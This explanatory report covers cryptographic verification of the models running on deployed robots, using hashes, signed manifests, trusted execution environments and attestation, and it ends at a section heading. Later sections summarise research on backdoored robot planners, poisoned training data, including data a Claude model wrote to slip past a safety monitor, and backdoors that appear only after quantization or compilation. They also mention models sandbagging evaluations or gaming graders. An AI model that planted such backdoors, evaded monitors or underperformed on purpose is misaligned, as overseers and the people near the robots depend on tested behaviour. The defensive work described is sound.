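# Verifying which model and weights are running inside a deployed robot or device

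## What has to be proved, and the terms it takes

Verifying a deployed model means finding out which AI model a robot or other device runs after it leaves the factory. Most of what needs checking is stored in a file. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, which are the numbers it learned in training, as well as its architecture and the code that runs it. Two robots of the same make can look identical but act differently because their weights differ. A tester usually examines one copy of a model in a laboratory. The maker then installs that model, or one derived from it, on a whole fleet, updates it over the network from time to time, and tells customers and authorities that it is the model that passed. Computer security has had tools for checking such claims about ordinary software for more than twenty years. These tools have been applied to AI models more recently, and to robots more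 recently still.

### One robot, several models

A humanoid robot that moves crates in a warehouse can serve as an example. The robot is invented, but all its parts have counterparts in real products or prototypes. An AI computer in its torso runs two learned models. The larger one, a vision-language-action model (VLA), turns camera images and a written or spoken instruction into movements. The smaller one, a motor-control model, turns those movements into joint commands many times a second and keeps the robot upright. A separate safety controller, a small industrial computer with its own program, can stop the robot whatever the models output. A planner, an even larger model in a cloud data centre, breaks the shift's work into instructions such as "take the blue crate to bay 4".

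Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a real humanoid with three networks stacked in much this way. One interprets scenes and language slowly, another produces joint targets 200 times a second, and the smallest, with 10 million parameters, issues actuator commands 1,000 times a second. The smallest network replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written C++ that an engineer could read line by line, so anyone who wants to verify the robot now has to verify that network's weights too.

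Other designs arrange these components differently. In *TANGO* (2026), a humanoid navigation project, the VLA runs on a server and only the motion tracker runs on the robot's own computer, so an inspector who checked only the robot would miss the VLA. In *Communication-Aware Robot Execution for Cloud Inference under Spatially Heterogeneous Connectivity* (2026), a cloud model makes the plan, and the onboard controller handles path-finding and local safety limits. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) covers layered humanoids of this kind, but also one, SENTINEL, that goes directly from language to low-level actions. Even the safety controller may come to include learned weights. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes a dedicated safety computer on the warehouse humanoid Digit that steps in when the main control system makes a bad decision. The company plans to add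 onboard human detection to the next version.

So "the model" on the example robot means at least three sets of weights, and each has related versions. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Parada (2026) announced a reasoning model, a VLA and a smaller VLA that runs on the robot itself, all under one product name. The smaller VLA is based on the company's Gemma models, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026). Parada reports that it adapts to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples. Such training ordinarily changes the weights, so many versions of the smaller VLA may exist. Makers also compress models to fit small computers, which changes the weights again. A laboratory may have tested only one of these versions, and the maker probably won't specify which in its brochure.

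### The claim in four links

Suppose the maker states that "this robot runs the tested, aligned model", where "aligned" means roughly that the model behaves as the people responsible for it intend. The statement is true only if four separate things are:

1. The model tested is the model signed, so that the file the maker approved for release is the one the laboratory examined.
2. The model signed is the model loaded into the robot's memory.
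3. The model loaded produces the actions, with nothing else moving the arms.
4. The test itself was sound.

Scher and Thiergart (2024) make a similar distinction for agreements between rival states in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They think confirming that the evaluated model is the deployed one is a fairly narrow technical problem, mostly solved in principle, while making evaluations measure what they should will take long scientific work.

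### The terms

A **hash** is a short fixed-length value computed from a file, and in practice it changes if any bit of the file changes. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns "hello" into 64 characters beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into 64 characters beginning 185f8db3. The hash of a weights file of many gigabytes is also 64 characters, so two people can compare their copies over the phone. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) reports ten trials in which the code of a guardrail, a program that screens an AI agent's output, was altered. The hash failed to match in all ten. A hash does not show how much a file has changed, however, and saving the weights in a different number format changes it as thoroughly as sabotage does.

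A **digital signature** is a value made with a private key that lets anyone with the public key check who approved a file and that it is unchanged. The maker of the warehouse robot keeps the private key at headquarters, signs the hash of each new VLA (or a manifest, if the model consists of many files) and builds the public key into every robot. An update from anyone else then fails the check. Encryption hides a file's contents but does not by itself prove who wrote them. The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) describes a flaw in firmware updates for robots from the Chinese maker Unitree. The updates were encrypted, but an attacker could obtain the key material, alter an update and have the robot trust it. The flaw appeared to affect everything Unitree was selling in February 2026.

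The program that checks a signature could itself be a fake, and so could whatever checks that program. The chain of checks has to start from a **root of trust**, the hardware or fixed code that every later check assumes is correct. On the example robot, it might be a small piece of code that the chip factory wrote permanently into the processor, together with a public key. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot safety, describes how this code verifies the next program to start, which verifies the one after it, and so on up to the core of the operating system. The survey adds that a root of trust does not show that the chip itself is free of malicious changes. If the factory put in the wrong code, all the later checks can pass without showing that the software is genuine.

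A **trusted execution environment (TEE)** is a part of a processor that isolates code and data from the rest of the system, including the operating system. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) lists three properties of a TEE: the operating system cannot access its memory, debugging tools do not work inside it, and it can produce signed proof of the code it is running. Malware that had taken over a robot's operating system could make an ordinary hashing program report any value, but it could not alter the same program inside a TEE. A robot's VLA does most of its arithmetic on an AI accelerator, and if the accelerator is separate from the main processor, designers have to extend the TEE to cover it.

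The **trusted computing base** is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. If the claim is that the VLA in memory has a certain hash, the base includes the processor, the start-up code, the hashing program and, if it can write to the memory holding the weights, the camera driver. Engineers try to keep the base small because a fault anywhere in it can make the claim false. They also try to have it measured. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for testing language models in which the signed report also covers the firmware and base software. When someone discovers a flaw in one version, users can stop accepting reports from it.

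**Remote attestation** puts these pieces together. It is a protocol in which a device sends a signed report of its hardware and software state to someone elsewhere. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), a proposal for checking the AI that helps to award research money, writes the report as

A = Sign_CPU(M ‖ nonce ‖ timestamp)

Here M is a chain of hashes over the code, weights, prompt template and security settings, and the double bars mean that the values are joined end to end. The nonce is a fresh random number from the party requesting the report, so an old report will fail the check. In the warehouse, the owner's server would send the robot a nonce, receive A, check the signature and compare M with the reference value, the known-good measurement from the testing laboratory. The robot is the attester, the server is the verifier, and the shift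 manager, who decides whether to let the robot onto the floor, is the relying party.

Buyers can confuse remote attestation with proof of identity or with paperwork. A robot can prove its serial number while running any software, and Feng and colleagues warn that authenticating a device does not establish its integrity. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* uses "attestation" for assurances about a model's fairness or performance, including records that a company keeps for its annual reviews. A supplier could therefore satisfy a purchase contract that asks only for "attestation" by providing a document.

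### How far cryptography reaches

Hashes can settle whether the tested model is the signed one, provided the laboratory hashes the copy it tested and publishes the result. But an honest maker will also fail this check if it modifies the model between outside testing and release, which Scher and Thiergart observe developers often do. Schnabl and colleagues offer a partial solution for compression, in which the TEE compresses the model itself and signs a statement linking the hash of the full version to the hash of the compressed one. This proves that the compressed model was derived from the full one, but not that the two behave the same. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, their compressed Llama model scored 51.4% inside the TEE, against 58.9% for the uncompressed model on a graphics processor, although the two runs also differed in context size.

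Cryptography can also show that the loaded model is the signed one, but the robot's ordinary start-up checks do not, because they end at the operating system. Feng and colleagues point out that VLA weights typically load after that and need a separate check of integrity and origin. A robot can therefore pass every start-up check and then load unsigned weights.

The connection from model to action is harder to prove. A chatbot acts by producing text, so Schnabl and colleagues can bind the model's hash, the user's prompt, the response and the audit score in one signed statement. In the humanoid, the VLA's output still has to pass through the motor-control model and the motor drives. An attacker who has compromised a low-level controller may override the VLA's commands, as Feng and colleagues note, while the VLA's hash still matches the expected value. Some overrides are legitimate, as when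 Digit's safety computer stops the robot. Speed is also an obstacle, because Jin and colleagues needed about 98 milliseconds to produce one attestation on Amazon's cloud hardware, and Figure describes joint targets that come every 5 milliseconds. Signing each target separately by that method would be about twenty times too slow, though other hardware may well be faster.

Cryptography can prove that a given test, run on a given model, gave a given score, which stops a maker from inventing results. It cannot prove that the test itself is sound, so a proven score can still mislead. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) changed the objects, starting positions, instructions and surroundings in LIBERO, a widely used benchmark for VLAs, and models that had scored above 90% on the standard version fell to 0.0%. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports a smaller drop for a newer model on a different set of variations, from 96.75%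 to 80.03% over 10,030 varied tasks. In both cases, a buyer who relied on the standard score would have overestimated the robot.

Those benchmarks measure skill, but the maker also claims that the model is "aligned", and the tests for alignment are worse. Scher and Thiergart list ways these tests can fail: evaluators may not draw out everything a model can do, and developers, or models themselves, may underperform on purpose. A chain of hashes could therefore correctly identify a model that its testers had misjudged.

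### Who wants proof, and who might cheat

The maker wants to know which version each robot in the fleet carries, at least so that it can plan a recall. The warehouse owner wants to know before the shift starts. An insurer tends to ask after an incident, and needs to know which version was running at a particular minute. Schnabl and colleagues describe a closely related case, in which a self-driving-car operator has to show in court after an accident that the model driving at the time had passed its audit. A regulator wants an answer that does not rest on the maker's word, possibly without receiving the weights, which makers guard as trade secrets. A bystander, such as a lorry driver waiting at the loading bay, faces the greatest physical risk but has no practical way to check what the robot is running, and so depends on one of the others having checked.

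What ought to satisfy any of them depends on whom they suspect.

If a remote attacker may have changed the model, a version number on the robot's own status page is worthless as proof. SC Media's *Two root remote code execution flaws found in Unitree G1 EDU robot* reports that the security researcher Olivier Laflamme showed that someone within Bluetooth range could, without pairing first, gain full control of the computer that runs the humanoid's locomotion. An attacker with that control can also change what the status page shows, so proof has to come from hardware that the operating system cannot override.

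A dishonest supplier can defeat checks based on hashes and signatures. Feng and colleagues describe backdoors that lie dormant in the low-level software a circuit-board vendor delivers with its boards. The robot's maker unknowingly signs the whole package, so the hashes match and the signature is genuine even though the software contains a backdoor. The useful proof here is provenance, the record of where a component came from and what was done to it, and someone has to examine that record before the maker signs.

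The robot's owner has physical access to it, tools and plenty of time. To make it pick faster, the owner might load untested weights while still telling the insurer that the machine is standard. Feng and colleagues warn that if a maker leaves the hardware debug ports open, someone with physical access can change actuator limits or bypass the start-up checks. The insurer therefore needs a report signed with a key that the owner cannot extract or copy, and must account for physical attacks on the chip that holds the key.

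The maker is the hardest party to check because it holds the signing key. If it gives the laboratory a cautious VLA and ships a faster one, all the signatures across the fleet will still be valid. *AEX* (2026), a scheme for signing the answers of online language models, acknowledges that an attestation from a malicious issuer proves only that this issuer signed it. Catching the maker requires a hash that the laboratory computed itself and a report signed with a key the maker does not control. The list of approved hashes must also be kept where the maker cannot secretly edit it. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* puts it in a transparency log, a public record that takes new entries but lets nobody secretly change or remove old ones.

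Jin and colleagues designed their system on the assumption that the developer may be dishonest. They acknowledge that such a developer can still run the genuine guardrail and craft the agent's output to get past it. The guardrail also makes mistakes when no one is trying to evade it. In their content-safety test, it caught 54% of the unsafe material.

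## Recording which model is meant: hashes, manifests and signatures

All the later checks compare a robot with a written record, so the record has to cover everything that can change what the robot does. The weights are the largest item, but an engineer could change how the warehouse humanoid behaves without altering any of them.

### What belongs in the record besides the weights

The VLA's configuration file specifies how many layers the network has, how wide they are and how they connect. The same weights arranged differently make a different model, if they work at all. A tokenizer splits the instruction "take the blue crate to bay 4" into pieces and replaces each with a number that the network can process. If someone swapped the numbers for "blue" and "red", the robot would fetch the wrong crate. Preprocessing code crops and resizes the camera images before they reach the network. Many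 VLAs also come with a small file of scaling factors that turn the network's outputs into joint movements, and a wrong factor can make the arm move twice as far as it should.

Makers often add an adapter, a small set of extra weights that lets a base model handle a new task or gripper. The planner in the data centre also has a system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each request. Spoczynski and Melara (2025) point out in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* that current methods check only the model file, so they miss a compromised library or hardware driver. These methods also cannot verify a combination of models, adapters and prompt templates as a whole while still checking its parts efficiently.

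The record should also include the inference engine, the program that carries out the network's arithmetic, because two engines can round numbers differently. A container image packs a program together with the libraries it needs, so one hash can identify the whole engine, though usually not the chip's driver. NVIDIA signs all the container images it publishes in NGC, its catalogue of AI software.

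Many robots load a file that a compiler has built from the published weights for the robot's chip, instead of the published weights themselves. The record needs to include the hash of this compiled file as well as the hash of the published weights, because a check on the robot will find the compiled file.

### From a folder of files to one signature

OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is a public format for such records. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, announced it for the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, hosts a program that puts the format into practice, in five steps:

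1. The program hashes every file in the model's folder. Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing*, part of its documentation, gives SHA-256 as the default. The program can also cut large files into 1 GB pieces and hash the pieces side by side.
2. It writes a manifest, a list of all the files with the path and hash of each.
3. The maker signs the manifest with a private key.
4. The program puts the manifest, the signature and whatever a checker needs to test the signature, such as a certificate, into a single file called a Sigstore bundle. The bundle is "detached": it travels alongside the model and leaves the model's own files unchanged.
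5. To verify the model, the checker tests the signature on the manifest, hashes the files again and compares the results with the list. One mismatch is enough to fail the model.

A toy model with three files shows the last step. The table gives the first eight characters of each SHA-256 hash. After the maker signed the model, someone changed the speed setting on the robot from 1 to 2.

| File | Text when signed | Hash in the manifest | Text on the robot | Hash recomputed on the robot |
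|---|---|---|---|---|
| weights | abc | ba7816bf | abc | ba7816bf |
| tokenizer | hello | 2cf24dba | hello | 2cf24dba |
| speed | 1 | 6b86b273 | 2 | d4735e3a |

The signature on the manifest is still valid because the manifest hasn't changed, but verification fails on the third row. An attacker could make the rows agree by writing the new hash into the manifest, but the signature would then no longer match, and only the maker's private key can produce a valid new one. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes a test of this kind of change on a real model, a 2-billion-parameter version of IBM's Granite. Verification failed after engineers signed the model and then deleted one small configuration file.

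Red Hat warns that signing each file separately would let users mix signed files that nobody meant to go together, such as weights from March with a configuration from June. Signing the whole model as one block prevents mixing, but a checker must then process the whole model to check any part. A manifest avoids both problems. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), adds that the program can compute one root hash from the manifest, so that other documents can refer to the model by a single value. A testing laboratory could print that value on its report.

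A manifest covers only the files the signer chose to include. By default the program skips Git (version-tracking) files, and the signer can exclude others. If a robot maker excluded the file of scaling factors and told customers to skip it when checking, anyone could edit that file and the check would still pass. A careful checker therefore reads the list of covered files as well as the result.

### How long the hashing takes

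If the humanoid's VLA has 3 billion parameters, its weights take up 6 GB at 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter. At 4 bits they take up 1.5 GB, plus a little for the extra numbers used for compression.

Published hashing speeds vary widely. Gan and Ghodsi (2025) report in *Sentry* that hashing GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters, takes up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor. If they stored it at the usual 32 bits per parameter, the model is about 6.4 GB and the speed is roughly 0.25 GB a second. At that speed, the 16-bit VLA would take about 24 seconds and the 4-bit one about 6. Spoczynski and Melara estimate that 10,000 models of 50 GB each would take 50 to 100 hours, or 1.4 to 2.8 GB a second. At those speeds, the 16-bit VLA would take between 2 and 4 seconds. Elsewhere in the paper they allow "several minutes" for 100 GB, which is slower. Sigstore ran its early benchmarks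 only once, on a server with 48 virtual processors and 200 GB of memory, so they are a poor guide to speeds on a robot's onboard computer.

A robot might take between a few seconds and half a minute to hash its VLA, which is tolerable at startup but far too slow to repeat before each movement. A GPU can do this much faster. Gan and Ghodsi used one to hash models while loading them, up to 269 times faster than their CPU baseline.

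### Whose key, and whom the checker has to trust

OMS lets the signer choose the key. The computation for checking a signature is much the same for any key, but the choice changes whom the checker has to trust.

| Signing method | What the checker needs beforehand | Whom or what the checker trusts |
|---|---|---|
| Bare key | The maker's public key, from a safe source | That source, and the maker's care of the private key |
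| Company certificate | The certificate of an authority that the checker accepts | The authority to have identified the maker correctly, and the maker's care of the private key |
| Keyless | The identity expected to sign, such as an email address, and the service that confirms it | The login service, the authority that issues the certificate, and the public log |

A bundle signed with a bare key includes the public key, but an attacker can sign a different bundle and include their own key. The checker therefore needs to get the maker's public key from somewhere else, which is one reason for a robot maker to build it into the machine. Certificates help when a checker deals with many makers, because one authority can vouch for all of them. A certificate that a company signs itself proves little more than a bare key. For either method, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) supports private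 keys held in a separate security device, which makes them harder to copy.

"Keyless" signing uses a key only briefly. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how the developer, or the automated training process, logs in through an identity service and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. Nobody has to guard a signing key for years, but someone who takes over the login account can still sign models. The transparency log is meant to address that risk.

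The log is a public list of signing events. Its operator hashes each entry, hashes those hashes together in pairs, and repeats this until one value, the root, remains. To prove that an entry is in the log, the operator supplies the few hashes the checker needs to recompute the root from that entry. For a log of a million entries, that takes about 20 hashes. If the operator later changed or removed an old entry, the root would change too, and anyone who had kept an earlier root could see that the new log did not extend the old one.

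Sigstore's program stores this proof in the bundle, so a checker can still verify the model after the short-lived certificate has expired. The log cannot stop a rogue employee from signing a model in the company's name, but it records the signature publicly, and Sigstore advises signers to watch the log for unexpected uses of their identity. A rogue signature can stay valid for as long as nobody notices it. Companies can run a private copy of the whole system. This suits a maker worried about outsiders, but it doesn't help a regulator who suspects the maker, unless an independent party keeps copies of the root.

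Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces*, argue that central systems of this kind fit robots badly. Many sites have no internet connection, and one or two engineers may look after dozens of machines. Sites also trust different publishers. A hospital may accept only those its medical regulator has cleared, while a warehouse accepts its own integrator. In their system, each site keeps a folder of public keys it trusts, and an engineer adds or removes a publisher by copying or deleting a file. They tested the system's strict mode with 1,000 trials each of packages from unknown publishers, altered packages, forged signatures and withdrawn keys, and it refused all 4,000. In its default mode, the system warns about unsigned packages and unknown publishers but still installs the packages.

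The case against Sigstore is less clear than the paper suggests. Its comparison lists Sigstore as unable to work offline, yet it also reports an offline test of Sigstore's Cosign tool. Each check took a median of 0.86 milliseconds, compared with 0.20 for the paper's own method, a difference nobody installing a robot update would notice. A site that relies on local keys also gives up the public log, and withdrawing a compromised key requires updating every machine that trusts it.

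Their option of requiring several signatures, for instance from the manufacturer, the customer and the regulator, is more useful to the suspicious regulator because the manufacturer then cannot approve a new model alone. In their tests, a file of three signatures took up 1,200 bytes, compared with 457 for one.

### One model, many hashes

The 16-bit VLA and its 4-bit copy have entirely different hashes, although most people would call them the same model. Quantization reduces the number of bits per weight by rounding each weight to one of a few levels, 16 in the case of 4 bits. Converting the model to another file format changes the hash just as completely, even when it keeps every number exactly and only stores them in a different order. A compiler merges steps and rearranges weights to suit one chip, so a maker that sells the humanoid with two generations of chip will have two compiled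 files. Some compilers also time several alternatives on the chip and keep the fastest, so compiling the same model twice can give two different files.

A checker that has only the hash of the tested model will therefore reject a robot running a legitimately converted copy. CoSAI asks producers to sign a model again every time they retrain, fine-tune, quantize or otherwise alter it. There can be many versions to track. Spoczynski and Melara describe a deployment with thousands of fine-tuned variants and several quantized versions. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* shows how a supplier can keep track of them. NVIDIA offers each model in several "profiles" for different hardware and number formats. Each profile points to a particular version in the catalogue, and the customer has to fetch the signature for that version.

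Separate signatures identify the copies, but to link them, someone has to sign a statement of where each one came from. CoSAI describes three kinds of signed claim: that a model has a certain hash, that a certain process made it from certain inputs, and that it has a certain property, such as a test score. The maker could sign a claim that the 4-bit file was made from the 16-bit one, and the laboratory could sign its test score for whichever file it tested.

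*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a detailed record for quantized models. It contains the hashes of the original weights and the quantized file, the quantization method, and the name and hash of the tool used. It also lists the largest and the mean squared rounding error for each layer, so a checker can reject a copy in which one layer has changed more than rounding would explain. The proposal is one person's draft, submitted to the body that sets internet standards, with an expiry date of 2 October 2026. *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, from C2PA, a coalition that sets standards for tracing digital content, describes a simpler approach in which a file's manifest can name its source as an "ingredient".

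These records are reliable only if the people who sign them are honest. A maker could quantize a different model and sign a statement naming the tested model as the source. A checker who cannot trust the maker needs the conversion done outside the maker's control, for instance inside a TEE, as Schnabl and colleagues did.

CoSAI and Sharif both call such signed statements "attestations", but these statements are not remote attestation. SLSA's *Software attestations*, part of a specification for software supply chains, warns against confusing the two.

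### Who signs models in 2026

NVIDIA is the clearest example of signing at scale. According to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, since March 2025 the company has signed every model that it publishes itself in NGC. NVIDIA explains that NIM, its packaged software for running models, automatically compares downloaded files with stored checksums. Customers don't necessarily verify the signature, because they have to do so separately by downloading the model, the signature and NVIDIA's certificate and running the signing program by hand.

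IBM signs its Granite models by the keyless method, under a named IBM identity. IBM's *Signature verification* calls the feature experimental and warns that it may change in ways that break existing checks. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) called version 1.0 of the signing program the first stable release, but version 1.1.1, from October 2025, was still labelled "alpha". Maruseac and colleagues also observed that public model-sharing sites such as Hugging Face and Kaggle give no indication that an uploaded model matches the one its developers meant to release.

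For robots, nobody appears to have published a count of how many models or software packages carry signatures. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2026) examined who publishes software for ROS, a widely used open-source system for building robots, but did not look at signatures. It collected 5,322 ROS-related code repositories and found 3,636 different owners and only 76 repositories marked as official. Downloads of ready-made ROS containers were more concentrated, with about 90% coming from well-known verified publishers, but the other 10% still amounted to 7.6 million downloads. An unofficial package may be good, but a robot maker that wanted every component signed would have to deal with a great many small projects or sign their work itself.

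Even a maker that starts with a signed NVIDIA model has to add a signature of its own after the first round of fine-tuning.

### What a valid signature shows

If verification succeeds, the checker knows that whoever controlled the signing key or account approved exactly these bytes, and that the bytes have not changed since. Verification does not reveal changes made before signing. NVIDIA signs models just before publishing them. CoSAI warns that an insider could alter a model between the end of training and publication, and recommends signing at both points.

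A valid signature does not show that a model is safe or works well. CoSAI says that a model's performance, fairness and robustness depend on its training and data. Google (2023), while promoting Sigstore for models, conceded that a signature "cannot answer every question" users have about a model. A maker can sign a model with harmful behaviour hidden in it, knowingly or not. The signature also stays valid when the maker has a newer, safer version. Qin and colleagues found that their system accepted every outdated package unless an engineer had set a minimum version.

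A valid signature also doesn't show that the signed model is running, because it covers only the files in storage. CoSAI advises checking the files immediately before the computer loads them into memory, which leaves less time for anyone to change them. Even so, the warehouse humanoid could keep a correctly signed VLA on its disk, pass every test described so far, and load a different one from another folder.

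## Checking the model's origin before signing it

The warehouse humanoid's models go through several steps before anyone signs them. The maker downloads a base model, fine-tunes it on recorded demonstrations and converts the result for the robot's chip. A build server then packs all the software into a factory image, the complete copy that goes onto each new robot. A harmful model, or the wrong one, can enter at any of these steps and still get a valid signature.

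### Downloading the base model

Many developers start from a model on a public hub such as Hugging Face, where almost anyone can upload files. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, reported that a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories there found five malicious models, which users had downloaded 2,428 times. Scans like this look for malicious code and would not detect weights trained to misbehave.

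The main campaign hid a Windows trojan, a program that gives an attacker remote control, inside model files. Robots' onboard computers usually run Linux, but the trojan could let an attacker steal the signing key from an engineer who prepares models on a Windows laptop. The attackers planted the trojan first and later changed the files so that the model would help activate it. An engineer who inspects a model should therefore record its hash and inspect any later version before accepting it.

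Attackers can now also automate the uploading. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes an agent that published a fake Llama model whose files stole passwords and keys. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog, the security company that discovered them, saw no sign of real victims. Fadilpašić's *'This one was different from anything we had handled before'* (2026) reports Hugging Face's confirmation in July 2026 that an AI agent had powered a cyberattack on the hub itself. If the original publisher has signed a model, checking that signature would expose any swap made by an intruder at the hub.

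Some file formats, such as pickle, Python's usual way of saving objects, can include instructions that run when someone opens the file. Scanners search such files for forbidden operations, but *PickleBall* (2025) demonstrates harmful files that leading scanners passed as harmless. One scanner that watches a file run recognised a harmful operation only after it had happened. *DITTO* (2026), which presents a newer scanner, describes seven test files that got past existing ones. Formats such as safetensors hold only numbers and labels, which removes this danger but not any backdoor in the numbers.

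Robotics software still uses pickle. The Hacker News (2026) reported a flaw rated 9.3 out of 10 for severity in LeRobot, Hugging Face's robotics platform. A network service in LeRobot loaded pickle data from unidentified senders, so a team that stores its weights in a safe format can still encounter pickle elsewhere in the same toolkit.

### A backdoor in a few extra numbers

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger is present. In *MuTRAP*, Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) hid backdoors in language models that plan household robots' tasks. Their set-up resembles the warehouse robot's planner. A large model runs on a central server, and a small set of learned numbers, called a soft prompt, adapts it to one robot's job. The attacker could not tamper with the robot or the large model, but either supplied the soft prompt's training data or had access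 to its training.

The team used 5,000 household plans for training and, in most experiments, poisoned a tenth of the data. They tested seven language models with up to 8 billion parameters, each with two trigger words. When an instruction contained a trigger, the planners produced the harmful plan 97.3% to 100% of the time. Without one, they behaved normally on at least 99.4% of inputs. In a household simulator, five backdoored planners completed slightly more ordinary tasks on average than their clean counterparts, for example 70.7% against 68.8% for Llama 2. A buyer's ordinary acceptance tests would therefore not have revealed the backdoor. The team also put a backdoored planner on a real robot arm and told it to serve an apple. When the instruction included the trigger, the plan ended with the robot cutting a toy hand.

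This attack changes the soft prompt but leaves the large model unchanged, so the model's hash is still correct. A manifest covers the change only if it includes the soft prompt.

*Silent Sabotage* (2026) describes a backdoor in which the robot's own history, rather than a word, triggers the harmful behaviour. The experiments covered three models with 27 to 72 billion parameters and ran each scenario ten times. The attack failed once, when the robot happened to start so near a door that it left the room before completing the 20 steps needed to activate the backdoor. Searching the instructions for odd words would not have found this trigger, and a tester who restarted the robot after every short task might never have seen the harmful behaviour.

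In *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026), some of the Binghamton researchers then worked on a defence in which a separate language model judges each plan before the robot carries it out. The judge checks the plan one action at a time, is shown only the objects that matter to the plan, and records what has changed, such as a cup that now contains bleach. To test the defence, the team inserted harmful behaviours from a handwritten set of 91 into 750 ordinary plans.

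The six models tested as judges caught between 51% and 96% of the harmful plans when they read each whole plan once. Working step by step helped the three weakest judges catch more. The other three caught about as many as before but raised more false alarms, for instance when a robot merely walked towards a bin. Almost a third of the plans that Grok-3-mini flagged when working step by step were harmless, compared with 7% in the single reading. In a real warehouse, where nearly every plan is harmless, false alarms would make up a much larger share of the flagged plans.

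PROTEA can stop a bad plan, but it doesn't locate or remove the backdoor, so a signer can't use it to determine whether a planner has one. It also depends on a trustworthy judge, which is another downloaded model whose origin someone has to check.

### Training data that passes inspection

A maker that does its own fine-tuning can inspect the data first, but examples that weaken a model's safety often contain nothing overtly harmful, so ordinary content filters struggle to flag them (*Follow the Gradient*, 2026). In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) gave a Claude model a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production. After enough attempts, Claude wrote data that passed the monitor and still made a small research model misaligned.

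Inspecting each batch of data separately can also miss behavior that a model learns only from the batches combined. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told a language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model, trained on these lists, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 clean lists, which the same model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on the mixture answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

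Their explanation is that the number task and the name Michael always appear together in the poisoned lists, so training can't separate them and tends to link the German to the task. Clean lists show the same task without the German, which leaves the name as the predictor of German. In another experiment, the poisoned examples showed a model gaming its grader under a special instruction. A model trained only on those examples gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that instruction. Mixing in clean examples raised the rate to 15.7%, while the rate under a normal instruction barely changed.

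These were two small language models and a handwritten-digit classifier, and the clean data usually had to resemble the poisoned data closely. But robot makers create much the same conditions when they buy demonstrations from a contractor and mix them with their own recordings of the same tasks. The contractor's batch could pass every test and still plant a backdoor in the combined model. Testing the final model is safer, but it would reveal the backdoor only if the testers happened to use the trigger.

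Better filters can partly help. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes a method that predicts which examples will misalign a model and removes them before training. On a dataset that had already passed OpenAI's filter, the method limited the added misalignment at least as well as every alternative on all four models tested.

### A conversion can change behaviour

Quantization is often the last change before a model goes onto a robot, and developers commonly check only that the smaller version still works well. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether that check is enough, using 51 combinations of model and number format. In ten of them, answer quality held up or improved while the model's refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 11 to 68 percentage points. Seven of the ten were among the 11 versions made with AWQ and GPTQ, two popular 4-bit methods.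 None of the 16 versions at 5 to 8 bits had the problem.

The models were chat models with at most about 7 billion parameters, and other language models judged them. Other studies disagree about how much harm quantization does. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) calls the results for quantization after training inconclusive and cites one study in which moderate quantization may have made models harder to trick. This disagreement is a reason to test each converted version, since nobody can predict from the method alone how a given model will turn out.

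Settings outside the weights can also affect a model's safety. A running language model keeps a cache of intermediate results, which some systems compress. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports tests on eleven models in which this compression alone made safety behaviour collapse, at 6 bits for Qwen but only at 2 bits for Gemma. Compressing the cache doesn't change the weights or their hash, so the manifest has to include the cache setting.

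An attacker can also plan for the conversion. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) built language models that behaved well at full precision but badly once someone else quantized them. The attacker has to fine-tune and publish the model and know which conversion methods people use, but doesn't need to control the person who converts it. Across three models and nine formats, the team raised the rate of insecure code after conversion by as much as 88.7 percentage points.

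Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, did something similar with three unmodified compilers. Four detectors found no backdoor in their six models before compilation, but afterwards the trigger worked every time. When the team compiled normal models and compared them with the originals on 100 random inputs, the decisions were identical. But when they searched 100 of the most popular models on Hugging Face for inputs on which compilation changed the decision, they found some in 31 of the models. A laboratory that tests only the published weights would miss both the deliberate backdoors and these accidental differences.

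### The build server and the signing key

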